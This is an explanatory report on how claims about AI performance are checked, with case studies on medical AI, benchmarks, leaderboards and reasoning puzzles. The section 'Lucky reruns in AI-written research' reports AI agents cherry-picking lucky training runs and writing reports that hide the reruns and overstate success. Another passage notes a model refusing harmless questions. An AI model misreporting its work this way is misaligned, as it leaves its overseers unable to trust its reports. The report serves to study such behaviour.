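| Cancers flagged | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Cancers not flagged | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| Healthy women flagged | 47 | 56 |

The exact detection rates are 7.54 and 9.33 per 1,000, a difference of about 208 women in the whole study. The AI also flagged a quarter of the "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after the woman has had a clear result. These are the most important cases for a better reader to catch. But after a flag on the old mammogram, doctors would still have had to recall the woman and find the tumour, and nobody can know how often they would have succeeded.

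Some of the publicity went further than the main results. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reported that the AI "significantly reduced false positives". But overall, the AI wrongly flagged 5.7% of healthy women and the first radiologist 4.8%, an increase small enough for the AI to count as not inferior. The statement may refer to women attending their first screening, among whom the AI recalled 39.3% fewer and found 8.8% more cancers. That result is useful because these women often get false alarms, but it does not describe everyone in the study.

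Comparing the AI with a single radiologist also overstates the gain for a British screening programme, where a second radiologist catches some of what the first misses. The practical question is what happens when an AI replaces the second radiologist and people settle its disagreements with the first.

The other *Nature Cancer* paper tested this by having 22 readers arbitrate such disagreements. The panels overruled the AI on 93 cancers that it had correctly flagged. The radiologist Etta Pisano had raised a similar concern in 2020, that a system might flag things radiologists cannot see. If a panel looks where the AI points and finds nothing, it has good reason to send the woman home, and she does not benefit from the AI's extra accuracy. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026) noted that the AI arrangement also needed a third expert more often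 than two human readers did. In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) of Google present the system as a way to reduce workload. It saves the second reading, but arbitration takes up some of the time saved.

The 2026 study supports the 2020 paper's claim that the system reduces missed cancers among British women. The reduction was 10.4 points, far too large to be due to chance, compared with an uncertain 2.7 points in 2020. The 2026 study did not reproduce the other British improvement, a 1.2-point reduction in false alarms. The two studies do not contradict each other, because the 2026 study used a particular version of the system (1.2), and a setting that flags women more readily would catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms. The 2020 paper's largest improvements came from American data, so a study of British women cannot test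 them.

The researchers also ran the system live on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, without letting its answers affect anyone's care. This shows that it can work with a busy clinic's equipment, which the Thai experience suggests is not guaranteed. To find out whether it helps patients, researchers would have to use the AI's reading in some women's care, then compare their later cancers and unnecessary tests with those of other women.

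Good results in the NHS do not refute the 2020 complaint about the missing training code, because a hospital can confirm that a finished system finds cancers without being able to reproduce how Google built it. The results are, however, evidence against taking the missing code as a sign that the system did not work.

### Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors

Microsoft tested its diagnostic system on written cases rather than on patients. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and gives one final diagnosis. A language model with access to the whole case serves as gatekeeper and reveals a finding only on request. If the published case does not mention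 a test, the gatekeeper generates a plausible made-up result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong choice.

Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests and one checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, treated antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered brain scans and got the diagnosis wrong after $3,431 of tests. MAI-DxO, using the same model, asked about hand sanitiser early and got the diagnosis right after $795 of tests.

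The preprint's main claim was that MAI-DxO reached 80% accuracy, "four times higher than the 20% average of generalist physicians". MAI-DxO's most accurate setting reached 85.5%. The 21 doctors practised in Britain or the United States and had a median of 12 years' experience, and the best of them scored 41%.

Critics objected to the test conditions. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the doctors had no search engines, textbooks, colleagues or specialists. Nori and colleagues had acknowledged this, explaining that the cases are online and a doctor with a search engine might find the answer. That justifies the ban, but the result then describes what doctors can do from memory, which is not how they handle a puzzling patient, and a headline about "physicians" should have said so.

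In October 2026, *Science* published a new version of the study in which some doctors could use references. According to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, these doctors could consult textbooks and search the internet.

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, difficult journal cases | 80% to 85.5% | 83% |
| Doctors without references | 19.9% | 22% |
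| Doctors with references | Not tested | 36% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | Not tested | 80% |
| Doctors, emergency cases | Not tested | 47% |

The critics were right that the ban on references mattered. Allowing references raised the doctors' score by 14 points and cut the system's advantage from nearly four times to 2.3 times. But the ban did not explain most of the gap, since 47 of the original 61 points remained. The system was also well ahead on the emergency cases, which answers another complaint, that the journal's cases are rare puzzles. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) used the fairer comparison, with references allowed, and described the tool as more than twice as accurate as general physicians.

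Both studies compared the AI with general doctors and included no specialists or teams, although a family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to a specialist. The preprint itself describes it as unrealistic to expect one doctor to master such a range of cases. A test built from these cases can show that an AI beats a generalist working alone, but it makes a comparison with hospitals almost impossible, because the journal publishes each case with its answer, usually after a hospital team has worked it out.

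The journal cases also include no healthy people and nobody with a trivial complaint, so Nori and colleagues said they could not measure false positives. A system tested only on serious illness might also diagnose it in people who don't have it. False alarms add up quickly when most patients do not have the disease, as the sepsis alarm showed.

The best-supported claim for Microsoft's panel is that it makes good models cheaper to use by ordering fewer tests. In the preprint, o3 scored 78.6% without the panel and 81.9% with it. That gain was not statistically significant, but the panel cut the cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 a case. It helped weaker models more, and the average gain across all the models was 11 points. The 2026 results look similar. In *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian report that draws on TechCrunch,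 Сизов (2026) says that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that the best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that the panel's own contribution was limited in the emergency cases.

Data leakage is a smaller worry. The journal is behind a paywall, but a model might still have seen old cases in training. Nori and colleagues therefore kept the 56 newest cases for a final test and found no drop in accuracy. In one caption they describe these cases as "provably outside the training corpora", but in the main text they say only that most of them appeared after the models' training ended. The caption slightly overstates the evidence, but the check is still reassuring.

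Microsoft announced the *Science* study under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence*. It also promised to release its evaluation code and began working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that the simulation had not established any effect on patients' health. The Boston study will include people with ordinary complaints whose symptoms have not been written up in advance.

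### The American Medical Association's objection

By then doctors were already arguing about how much such results prove. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026) appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. Its authors include the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla. The paper argues that AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five tasks: getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. It also argues that once AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, having a doctor correct it will tend to make care worse.

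John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), rejected this. In *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper*, Landymore (2026) reports two of his objections, first published in *Wired*: some of the studies behind the paper are simulations rather than blinded experiments, and some contradict its conclusion. Whyte's example was a February article in *Nature*, which found that most patients struggled to get the expertise they needed from a chatbot.

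Whyte is right about the simulations. Medical Economics lists an AI "diagnostic orchestrator" among the paper's evidence. This is almost certainly Microsoft's system, which was tested without patients. The *Nature* example is also good because it concerns the step that a simulation leaves out. Microsoft's gatekeeper answers every clear question accurately and in clinical language, but a frightened patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. This is a bigger problem for AI working alone than for AI working with a doctor, who can examine the patient.

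But the AMA's objection does not show that the paper is wrong. Simulations are fair evidence of diagnostic skill, though weak evidence about patients' health, and in the Thai study of eye disease, an AI tested on real patients did at least as well as specialists. Whyte also asked, in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in an emergency room. That question partly addresses a claim the paper did not make, because the paper is about "cognitive" tasks.

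The paper is also more cautious than its coverage. Landymore's headline describes it as "finding" that AI now outperforms doctors, but Axios calls it an opinion piece and Medical Economics a perspective essay. The paper reviews the literature published since January 2024, but its main conclusion is a forecast. It says that better care from AI alone "in the near future" is "unsettling but seems probable" (quoted in epocrates, 2026), and it expects AI alone to be ready for some kinds of work by 2030. The claim that AI already matches doctors at all five tasks, however, needs evidence now.

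Both sides have a stake in the debate. The AMA represents doctors, whose work is in question. Khosla discloses in *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* that he has invested in a primary-care start-up co-founded by his son. Doctors supervise the AI at that company, the arrangement the *JAMA* paper predicts will lose out.

The NHS arbitration study bears on the paper's boldest claim, that human oversight makes a good AI worse. The panels dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. But their job was also to dismiss false alarms, and the AI raised more of those than the first radiologist did. Neither the missed cancers nor the dismissed false alarms alone can show whether the panels did more harm than good. Researchers would have to weigh the cancers missed against the healthy women spared further tests.

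## Auditing benchmark scores and claims about reasoning

Nobody disputed the scores in Microsoft's first study of its diagnostic system, but critics objected to comparing them with the scores of doctors who had no reference books. Disputes over benchmarks are usually about such comparisons, because companies rarely report the wrong score. Epoch AI compared the scores that seven developers had reported on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with its own runs of the same models. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. Six of the seven reported scores were higher than Epoch's, but the average difference was only about one percentage point, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch's check could have missed inflation of a point or two, and it covered only one model per company and one benchmark. Benchmarks also vary in quality. Of eight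 that Epoch reviewed for Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it rated three flawed and could verify only one.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model scored "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers. According to Tech Brew (2024), a separate paper had already put GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam at 297, enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam.

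The 90th-percentile figure for GPT-4's bar exam score came from a comparison with people who took Illinois's February exam. A percentile depends on who else took the test. Most new law graduates sit the exam in July, and many February test-takers have already failed once. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, compared the same score with other groups.

| Compared with | Overall percentile | Essays only |
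|---|---|---|
| Illinois test-takers, February | About 90th | Not given |
| Illinois test-takers, July | 68th to 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 42nd |

The July figures are those reported by Tech Brew and VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, and Boing Boing (2024) quotes the estimates for first-time takers.

An example with invented shares shows how the group can make this much difference. Suppose a score of 297 beats 95% of people retaking the exam and 62% of people taking it for the first time. If repeaters are 80% of the February group and 20% of the July group, the percentiles are:

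February: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 62 = 88.4

July: 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 62 = 68.6

According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez told a continuing-education course that the fairest comparison was with first-time takers, or with people who passed if the aim was to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. Counting only people who passed lowers GPT-4's percentile further, because everyone who failed scored below its 297. GPT-4 outscored 62 of every 100 first-time takers, so if 25 of them failed, it outscored 37 of the 75 who passed, which puts it at about the 49th percentile.

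The researchers who first calculated the percentile rejected the re-estimate, according to VnExpress. Their figure was right for the February group. But readers will take "test-takers" to mean ordinary candidates, and the 90th percentile overstated how the program compared with them. The program did pass, which was more remarkable in 2023 than its percentile.

### Publishing the best of many scores

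Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating players who have not all met each other. On the Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 51.6%.

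Each score contains some luck, since a model may happen to meet generous voters or easy opponents. Suppose a company enters several identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, and luck makes each copy's measured score either 1,190 or 1,210 with equal probability. A single copy scores 1,200 on average. If the company enters two and publishes only the better score, it gets 1,210 unless both copies were unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time. The average published score is then

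0.75 × 1,210 + 0.25 × 1,190 = 1,205

With five copies it is 1,209.4. Every vote was genuine and the model is no better, but the published score is too high.

Real errors are distributed more like a bell curve, so the gain keeps rising slowly as the company enters more copies. The table gives the average gain in points for two sizes of random error, measured by standard deviation.

| Copies entered | Error of 5 points | Error of 10 points |
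|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 |

The Arena let companies test unreleased models under false names and did not publish the scores of models that they never released. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) traced 27 of these private models to Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they had started the study after noticing that the Arena showed one of their models to voters less often than its rivals.

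They also tried the practice themselves, entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models from other companies ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 17-point difference between the two identical copies is ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlap. This is correct, but it hardly answers the critics, because a company that publishes the best of several scores benefits from such noise.

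The operators had a much better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 points from testing 20. The result depends mainly on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had to assume. The operators ran their own simulation with real Arena data and identical models, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which matches the table's column for a 5-point error. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that this kind of bias is proportional to √(log M / n) for M variants and n votes, so four times as many votes would halve it.

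The site's operators also argued that the bias disappears as new votes come in after release, but it shrinks only gradually. If a score starts 11 points too high on 3,000 votes, and the site adds 2,000 fresh votes to the same pool, about 6.6 points of the excess remain (11 × 3,000/5,000). The operators promised that if a company had tested more than ten models at once, they would mark its model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 post-release votes. Counting only the fresh votes would remove the bias completely.

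Private testing can benefit a company through luck, but it also helps the company find the variant that voters like best. The operators consider this help part of the benchmark's purpose, and it is fair if the company then releases that variant. But according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, when Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, users could not see why it ranked so high. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one they could use.

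A model can also improve on this kind of test without improving much at anything else. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in one model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. Arena's operators objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not hold for human voters.

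The two sides disagree about whether the policy was secret. The operators published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and said any company could enter as many as the site could handle. They also promised to "explicitly state" in future that companies may test several variants, which suggests the old rules did not make this clear.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the operators' first response did not address the point about withdrawn scores. Their longer reply did not offer to publish those scores either. An 11-point excess is small, but a reader of the leaderboard cannot tell whether a score was the company's only attempt or was chosen from 27.

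### Lucky reruns in AI-written research

AI agents now write up their own experiments, and Epoch AI found two of them choosing lucky results in much the same way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better way of training a language model. Neither had seen a recent paper in which human researchers had done this with SDPO, a method that lets a model learn from its earlier mistakes.

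On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. It also slowed training, and at equal running time it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The write-ups made the work look better than this. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can produce a good score by chance, and the records of their work show that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also explained their methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or came from earlier work.

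Epoch's researchers found this out because they had the full records. A reader with only the write-ups would have seen two plausible reports of success, and most readers of a company's technical report have only the write-up. The test covered a single research problem, so it cannot show how often agents do this. A second group, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, also found that agents struggle with open-ended research, and warned that its own well-known views might have influenced its work.

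### Right once or right every time

Most published scores are averages over single attempts. A company that wants to run the same task thousands of times also needs to know how consistently a model gets it right. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 136 groups of four closely related questions. The 544 questions are easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team ran each question six times on each of 18 models and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

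If a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get 16 in a row right only 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 72% of the time. The last column of the table shows the result of the same calculation for five of the models.

| Model | Right on one try | Right 16 times in a row | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
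| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The models scored much higher than they would have if their errors had been independent, because many of their mistakes were on a few questions that they got wrong nearly every time. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than seven points apart on the usual measure and more than 29 points apart on the strict one. Part of that difference comes from Opus 5.5 declining to answer some harmless questions. It would have scored 67.4% if Kelly and colleagues had counted those refusals and a few cut-off answers as correct.

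People given the original question from each group answered 90.8% correctly on one try, which is lower than any of the top ten models scored on the full set. Kelly and colleagues had already removed every question that fewer than three of four people solved; before that, people had scored 80.3%. The study is therefore not proof that the best models fail at things people always get right, though it is easy to misread that way. The team did not give people the variants or ask them any question twice, so nobody knows how often a person would be right 16 times in a row. The people also worked without calculators, and most of their wrong answers were slips.

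The team kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier set had got it wrong, so the scores do not measure performance on everyday requests. The paper's "reliability gap" for each model compares a very strict standard with a very lenient one, which requires only one correct answer in 16 tries and which nearly every model meets. The finding about vision is harder to dismiss. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and people did best on images.

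Inconsistency is only one reason why high scores may not translate into useful work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train their models for the test. The leading models scored 65% on tasks taken from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research.

### Apple's puzzles

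In June 2025 researchers at Apple criticised other companies' reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

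The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles reached a certain size. Near that size, they also began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

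The best-known reply was Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by the model Claude Opus. Its strongest point was that Apple had included river-crossing puzzles with no solution and marked every answer to them wrong. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. With a boat for three people, six or more pairs cannot all cross. The revised paper leaves these cases out but understates the problem, saying only that the larger puzzles need a bigger boat, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure".

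Lawsen's other main objection was that the models ran out of tokens, the words or pieces of words they write in. A move takes about ten tokens, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000. Listing the moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, but 13 disks take about 82,000, so no model with that limit could have listed them all. Apple dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

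That does not explain failures at eight disks, which need only about 2,600 tokens. The first version of Lawsen's reply seemed to explain them because it wrongly assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would use up the available tokens at seven or eight disks. Readers pointed out this error. The draft also stated five tokens per move but used ten in its formulas. After the corrections, Lawsen argued instead that models choose to stop early, and quoted one model's statement that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

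Some models probably did stop early, but Apple had evidence of a different failure. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. A model that could solve the puzzle and was only shortening its output would stop without making an illegal move.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. This shows that they knew the method, a famous programming exercise, but not that they could carry it out by hand. Lawsen also ran too few trials to establish a reliable success rate. Apple's researchers replied that they were testing whether models can follow steps reliably, just as a teacher may ask students to solve an integral by hand although software can do it.

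Neither side paid enough attention to the scoring. One wrong move fails the whole puzzle, so a small, constant error rate can look like a collapse as puzzles get longer. With no change in its ability to reason, a model that gets each move right 99% of the time completes a 31-move puzzle 73% of the time, a 255-move puzzle 8% of the time and a 1,023-move puzzle almost never.

This cannot be the whole explanation either. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made a mistake before move 50 with 12. It could also solve towers that take 31 moves while failing river crossings that take 11. Apple's researchers suggested that the models had seen few examples of larger river puzzles because these are rare on the web. That is a sensible guess, but if it is right, the failure comes from training data, which companies can change, and the case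 for a fundamental barrier is weaker.

The models of early 2025 did make mistakes in long sequences of simple steps that were well within their length limits. Concluding from these mistakes that the whole approach faced a barrier understated what the approach could do.

### The case against underclaiming

Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, gave the error that name in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He argued that researchers had reacted to hype by understating what language models could do, often by quoting old results as if they were current. For example, Jia and Liang showed in 2017 that adding a misleading sentence to a passage could confuse systems that answered questions about it, lowering the best system's score from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, with about half the error rate, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a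 weakness of "current deep learning systems".

Bowman then examined ten papers from a 2021 conference on the weaknesses of language models. None had tested a model newer than summer 2019. Careful analysis takes time, so the delay is understandable, but a reader who compares this year's successes with the failures of models three years older will misjudge both.

Tests built from a model's own mistakes cause a similar problem. If researchers keep only the questions a model gets wrong, that model will score zero however good it is. Scores on the test may still be useful for comparing other models, but they don't measure any model's general ability. Humanity's First Exam largely avoids this problem because 16 of its 18 models came out after Google finished collecting the questions.

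Bowman argues that underclaims do practical harm because they make critics less credible. Suppose a company uses a model to sort job applications, and researchers tell it that such models do not understand language. The company can see that the model sorts applications well enough for its purposes, so it stops listening to the researchers, even when they show that the model is biased. People who underestimate current systems will also prepare too late for stronger ones.

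Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, were more worried about overstating AI's abilities than understating them. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, loosely means a system with broad, human-like ability. Companies have a financial stake in AGI, and people readily see human qualities in things that lack them. The paper cites an experiment in which volunteers did better at a task merely because they wrongly believed an AI was helping them.

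Altmeyer and colleagues mainly criticized a 2023 study that had found a "map of the world" inside a language model. The study's researchers fed place names to the model, recorded the activity of its artificial neurons and fitted a simple formula that predicted each place's latitude and longitude from that activity. Altmeyer and colleagues ran a similar test on a small, untrained network. They gave it noisy coordinates mixed with random numbers, and the formula still recovered a rough map. An untrained network understands nothing, so a map of this kind is not evidence of understanding.

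The experiment supports that conclusion but not a stronger one. The researchers had put the coordinates into their network, so recovering them was unsurprising. A language model gets only the name of a place and must have learned its location during training. Whether that counts as understanding depends on how the term is defined, and the existence of a map is not enough to settle the question.

Bowman and Altmeyer's team disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bowman accepts that hype does real damage, and Altmeyer's team objects to an interpretation rather than to any test score. They differ over which mistake is more dangerous. Altmeyer's team is more convincing when the evidence is a pattern inside a model, because such patterns are easy to find and to interpret too generously. Bowman's warning applies more to statements about what models cannot do, which go out of date quickly.

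### Criticisms that later models have overtaken

Several of the criticisms in this dispute have become dated. Martínez's percentiles are still a good correction of OpenAI's statement about GPT-4's bar exam score, but GPT-4 is now many generations old, and the percentiles don't show how a current model would do on the exam.

Apple's suggestion of a fundamental barrier to reasoning has held up worst. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest level of that mathematics benchmark in early 2026, and Fable 5 later reached 88%. Extra reasoning also helps with the kind of task that Apple studied. When Kelly and colleagues let Gemini 4 Carbon reason at length, its consistent score on easy arithmetic and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. These tests did not repeat Apple's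 puzzles, so they do not show how many disks a 2026 model can move by hand. But AI systems now prove theorems that had long been open, so reasoning evidently did not hit a general barrier at its 2025 level.

Altmeyer and colleagues played down the success of DeepMind's AlphaGeometry because geometry is a closed system that much older programs could also handle. That argument was reasonable in 2024, but it does not apply to models that have since solved open problems across many fields of mathematics. Whether those models count as AGI still depends on how the term is defined.

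The newest criticisms will also become outdated. Claude Fable's score for answering Google's easy questions 16 times in a row rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2, so critics who quote either figure need to state the version.

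## Surveys of many papers: how common overstatement is

People write about disputes like the one over GPT-4's bar exam because they are striking, so such cases cannot show how often AI papers overstate their results. To estimate that, researchers apply the same checks to many papers and count the faults. Four large surveys found serious weaknesses in roughly half or more of the papers examined, but none separates company papers from academic ones.

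### AI compared with doctors

In *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) searched medical databases for peer-reviewed studies, published from 2010 to June 2019, that compared deep-learning systems with human experts at reading medical images. They found 81 studies without random assignment, and 61 of the abstracts described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians. Using a standard questionnaire, they rated 58 of the 81 studies (72%) as having a high risk of bias. Common faults were including too few patients and failing to account for models fitting their training data too closely.

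The human comparison groups were often small too, with a median of four experts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that individual experts' accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points around their profession's average. The average of four experts then has a standard error of 8/√4 = 4 points, so a system could beat this panel by 5 points and still be no better than the profession's average.

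Only six of the systems had been tested in a working clinic. Nagendran and colleagues also found two completed randomised trials, with opposite results. In one, a system for diagnosing childhood cataracts was right 87% of the time, compared with 99% for senior consultants. It had scored 98% in a non-randomised trial. In the other randomised trial, doctors who had an AI alert during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 29% of patients, compared with 20% without it.

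A high risk of bias means that a study's methods could have produced a misleading result, not that they did. The ratings involve judgement, and the questionnaire was designed for conventional statistical models. Still, a larger review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, also found weaknesses in study methods. Of the 535 deep-learning papers it covered from 2015 to 2019, 98% used old records and only 77 (14%) included external validation.

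More recent reviews of narrower topics report similar problems. Most of the 27 studies in *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* fell short of reporting standards, and most of those in *Artificial Intelligence in Laryngeal Cancer Detection* had no external validation data. Comparison groups seem larger in *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, which reviewed 56 cancer models and found an average of 12 clinicians per model. This is weak evidence of progress, because the review included only externally validated models and one comparison with 109 clinicians raises the average.

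### Data leakage across the sciences

Scientists in many fields now treat a trained model's accuracy as evidence for a scientific claim. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered reviews by other researchers that had found data leakage in such work, and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running tally, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by its last update in May 2024.

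Those totals don't show how many papers were free of leakage, but 20 of the 41 reviews in the tally state how many papers they examined. Together, these 20 reviews found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. One review of legal research accounts for more than a quarter of the 560, and without it the share is 48%. The table shows how widely the reviews differ.

| Field and year of review | Papers examined | Papers with problems | Share |
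|---|---|---|---|
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 | 91% |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| Computer security, 2022 | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Radiology, 2021 | 62 | 16 | 26% |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 | 15% |
| All 20 reviews | 1,014 | 560 | 55% |

The 55% is probably too high as an estimate for all such research, because the tally includes only reviews that found errors and uses a broad definition of leakage that covers test data drawn from the wrong population. The total of 648 is certainly too low, since nobody has checked most papers. Kapoor and Narayanan call it a vast underestimate in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*. They suspect that medical fields dominate the list because medical researchers put more effort into checking work in their own field, so a field with few entries may just have been checked less.

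They also checked four prominent papers that had reported that complex models predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, and found leakage in all four. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, which let information pass between the two. Another used variables that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression, much as in the aftershock dispute. According to Princeton University's page, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers.

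### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

Engineers predict how air or water will flow by approximately solving equations such as Navier–Stokes on a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answer faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every paper up to April 2023 that compared the speed of such a network with that of a standard method. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that the network was faster. By their assessment, 60 of the 76 (79%) used a weak baseline.

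They set two rules for comparing methods fairly. The first is to compare them at equal accuracy or equal running time. Suppose a network is 500 times faster than a standard program on a 64 × 64 grid, but less accurate. The program could also give up some accuracy by using an 8 × 8 grid, which has 64 times fewer points and usually allows time steps eight times longer. That cuts the work by a factor of 64 × 8 = 512. If the program is then as accurate as the network, the network has no real advantage. The second rule is to choose an efficient standard method for the problem, since some are hundreds of times faster than others.

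McGreivy and Hakim then reran the comparisons from ten papers with stronger baselines. The table shows five of them.

| Problem | Citations by July 2023 | Network's reported speed | Speed against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow | 941 | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Substance carried along by a flow | 911 | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Two-dimensional flow | 429 | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
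| Burgers' equation, a simplified model of flow | 12 | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, often used to find pressure | 2 | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

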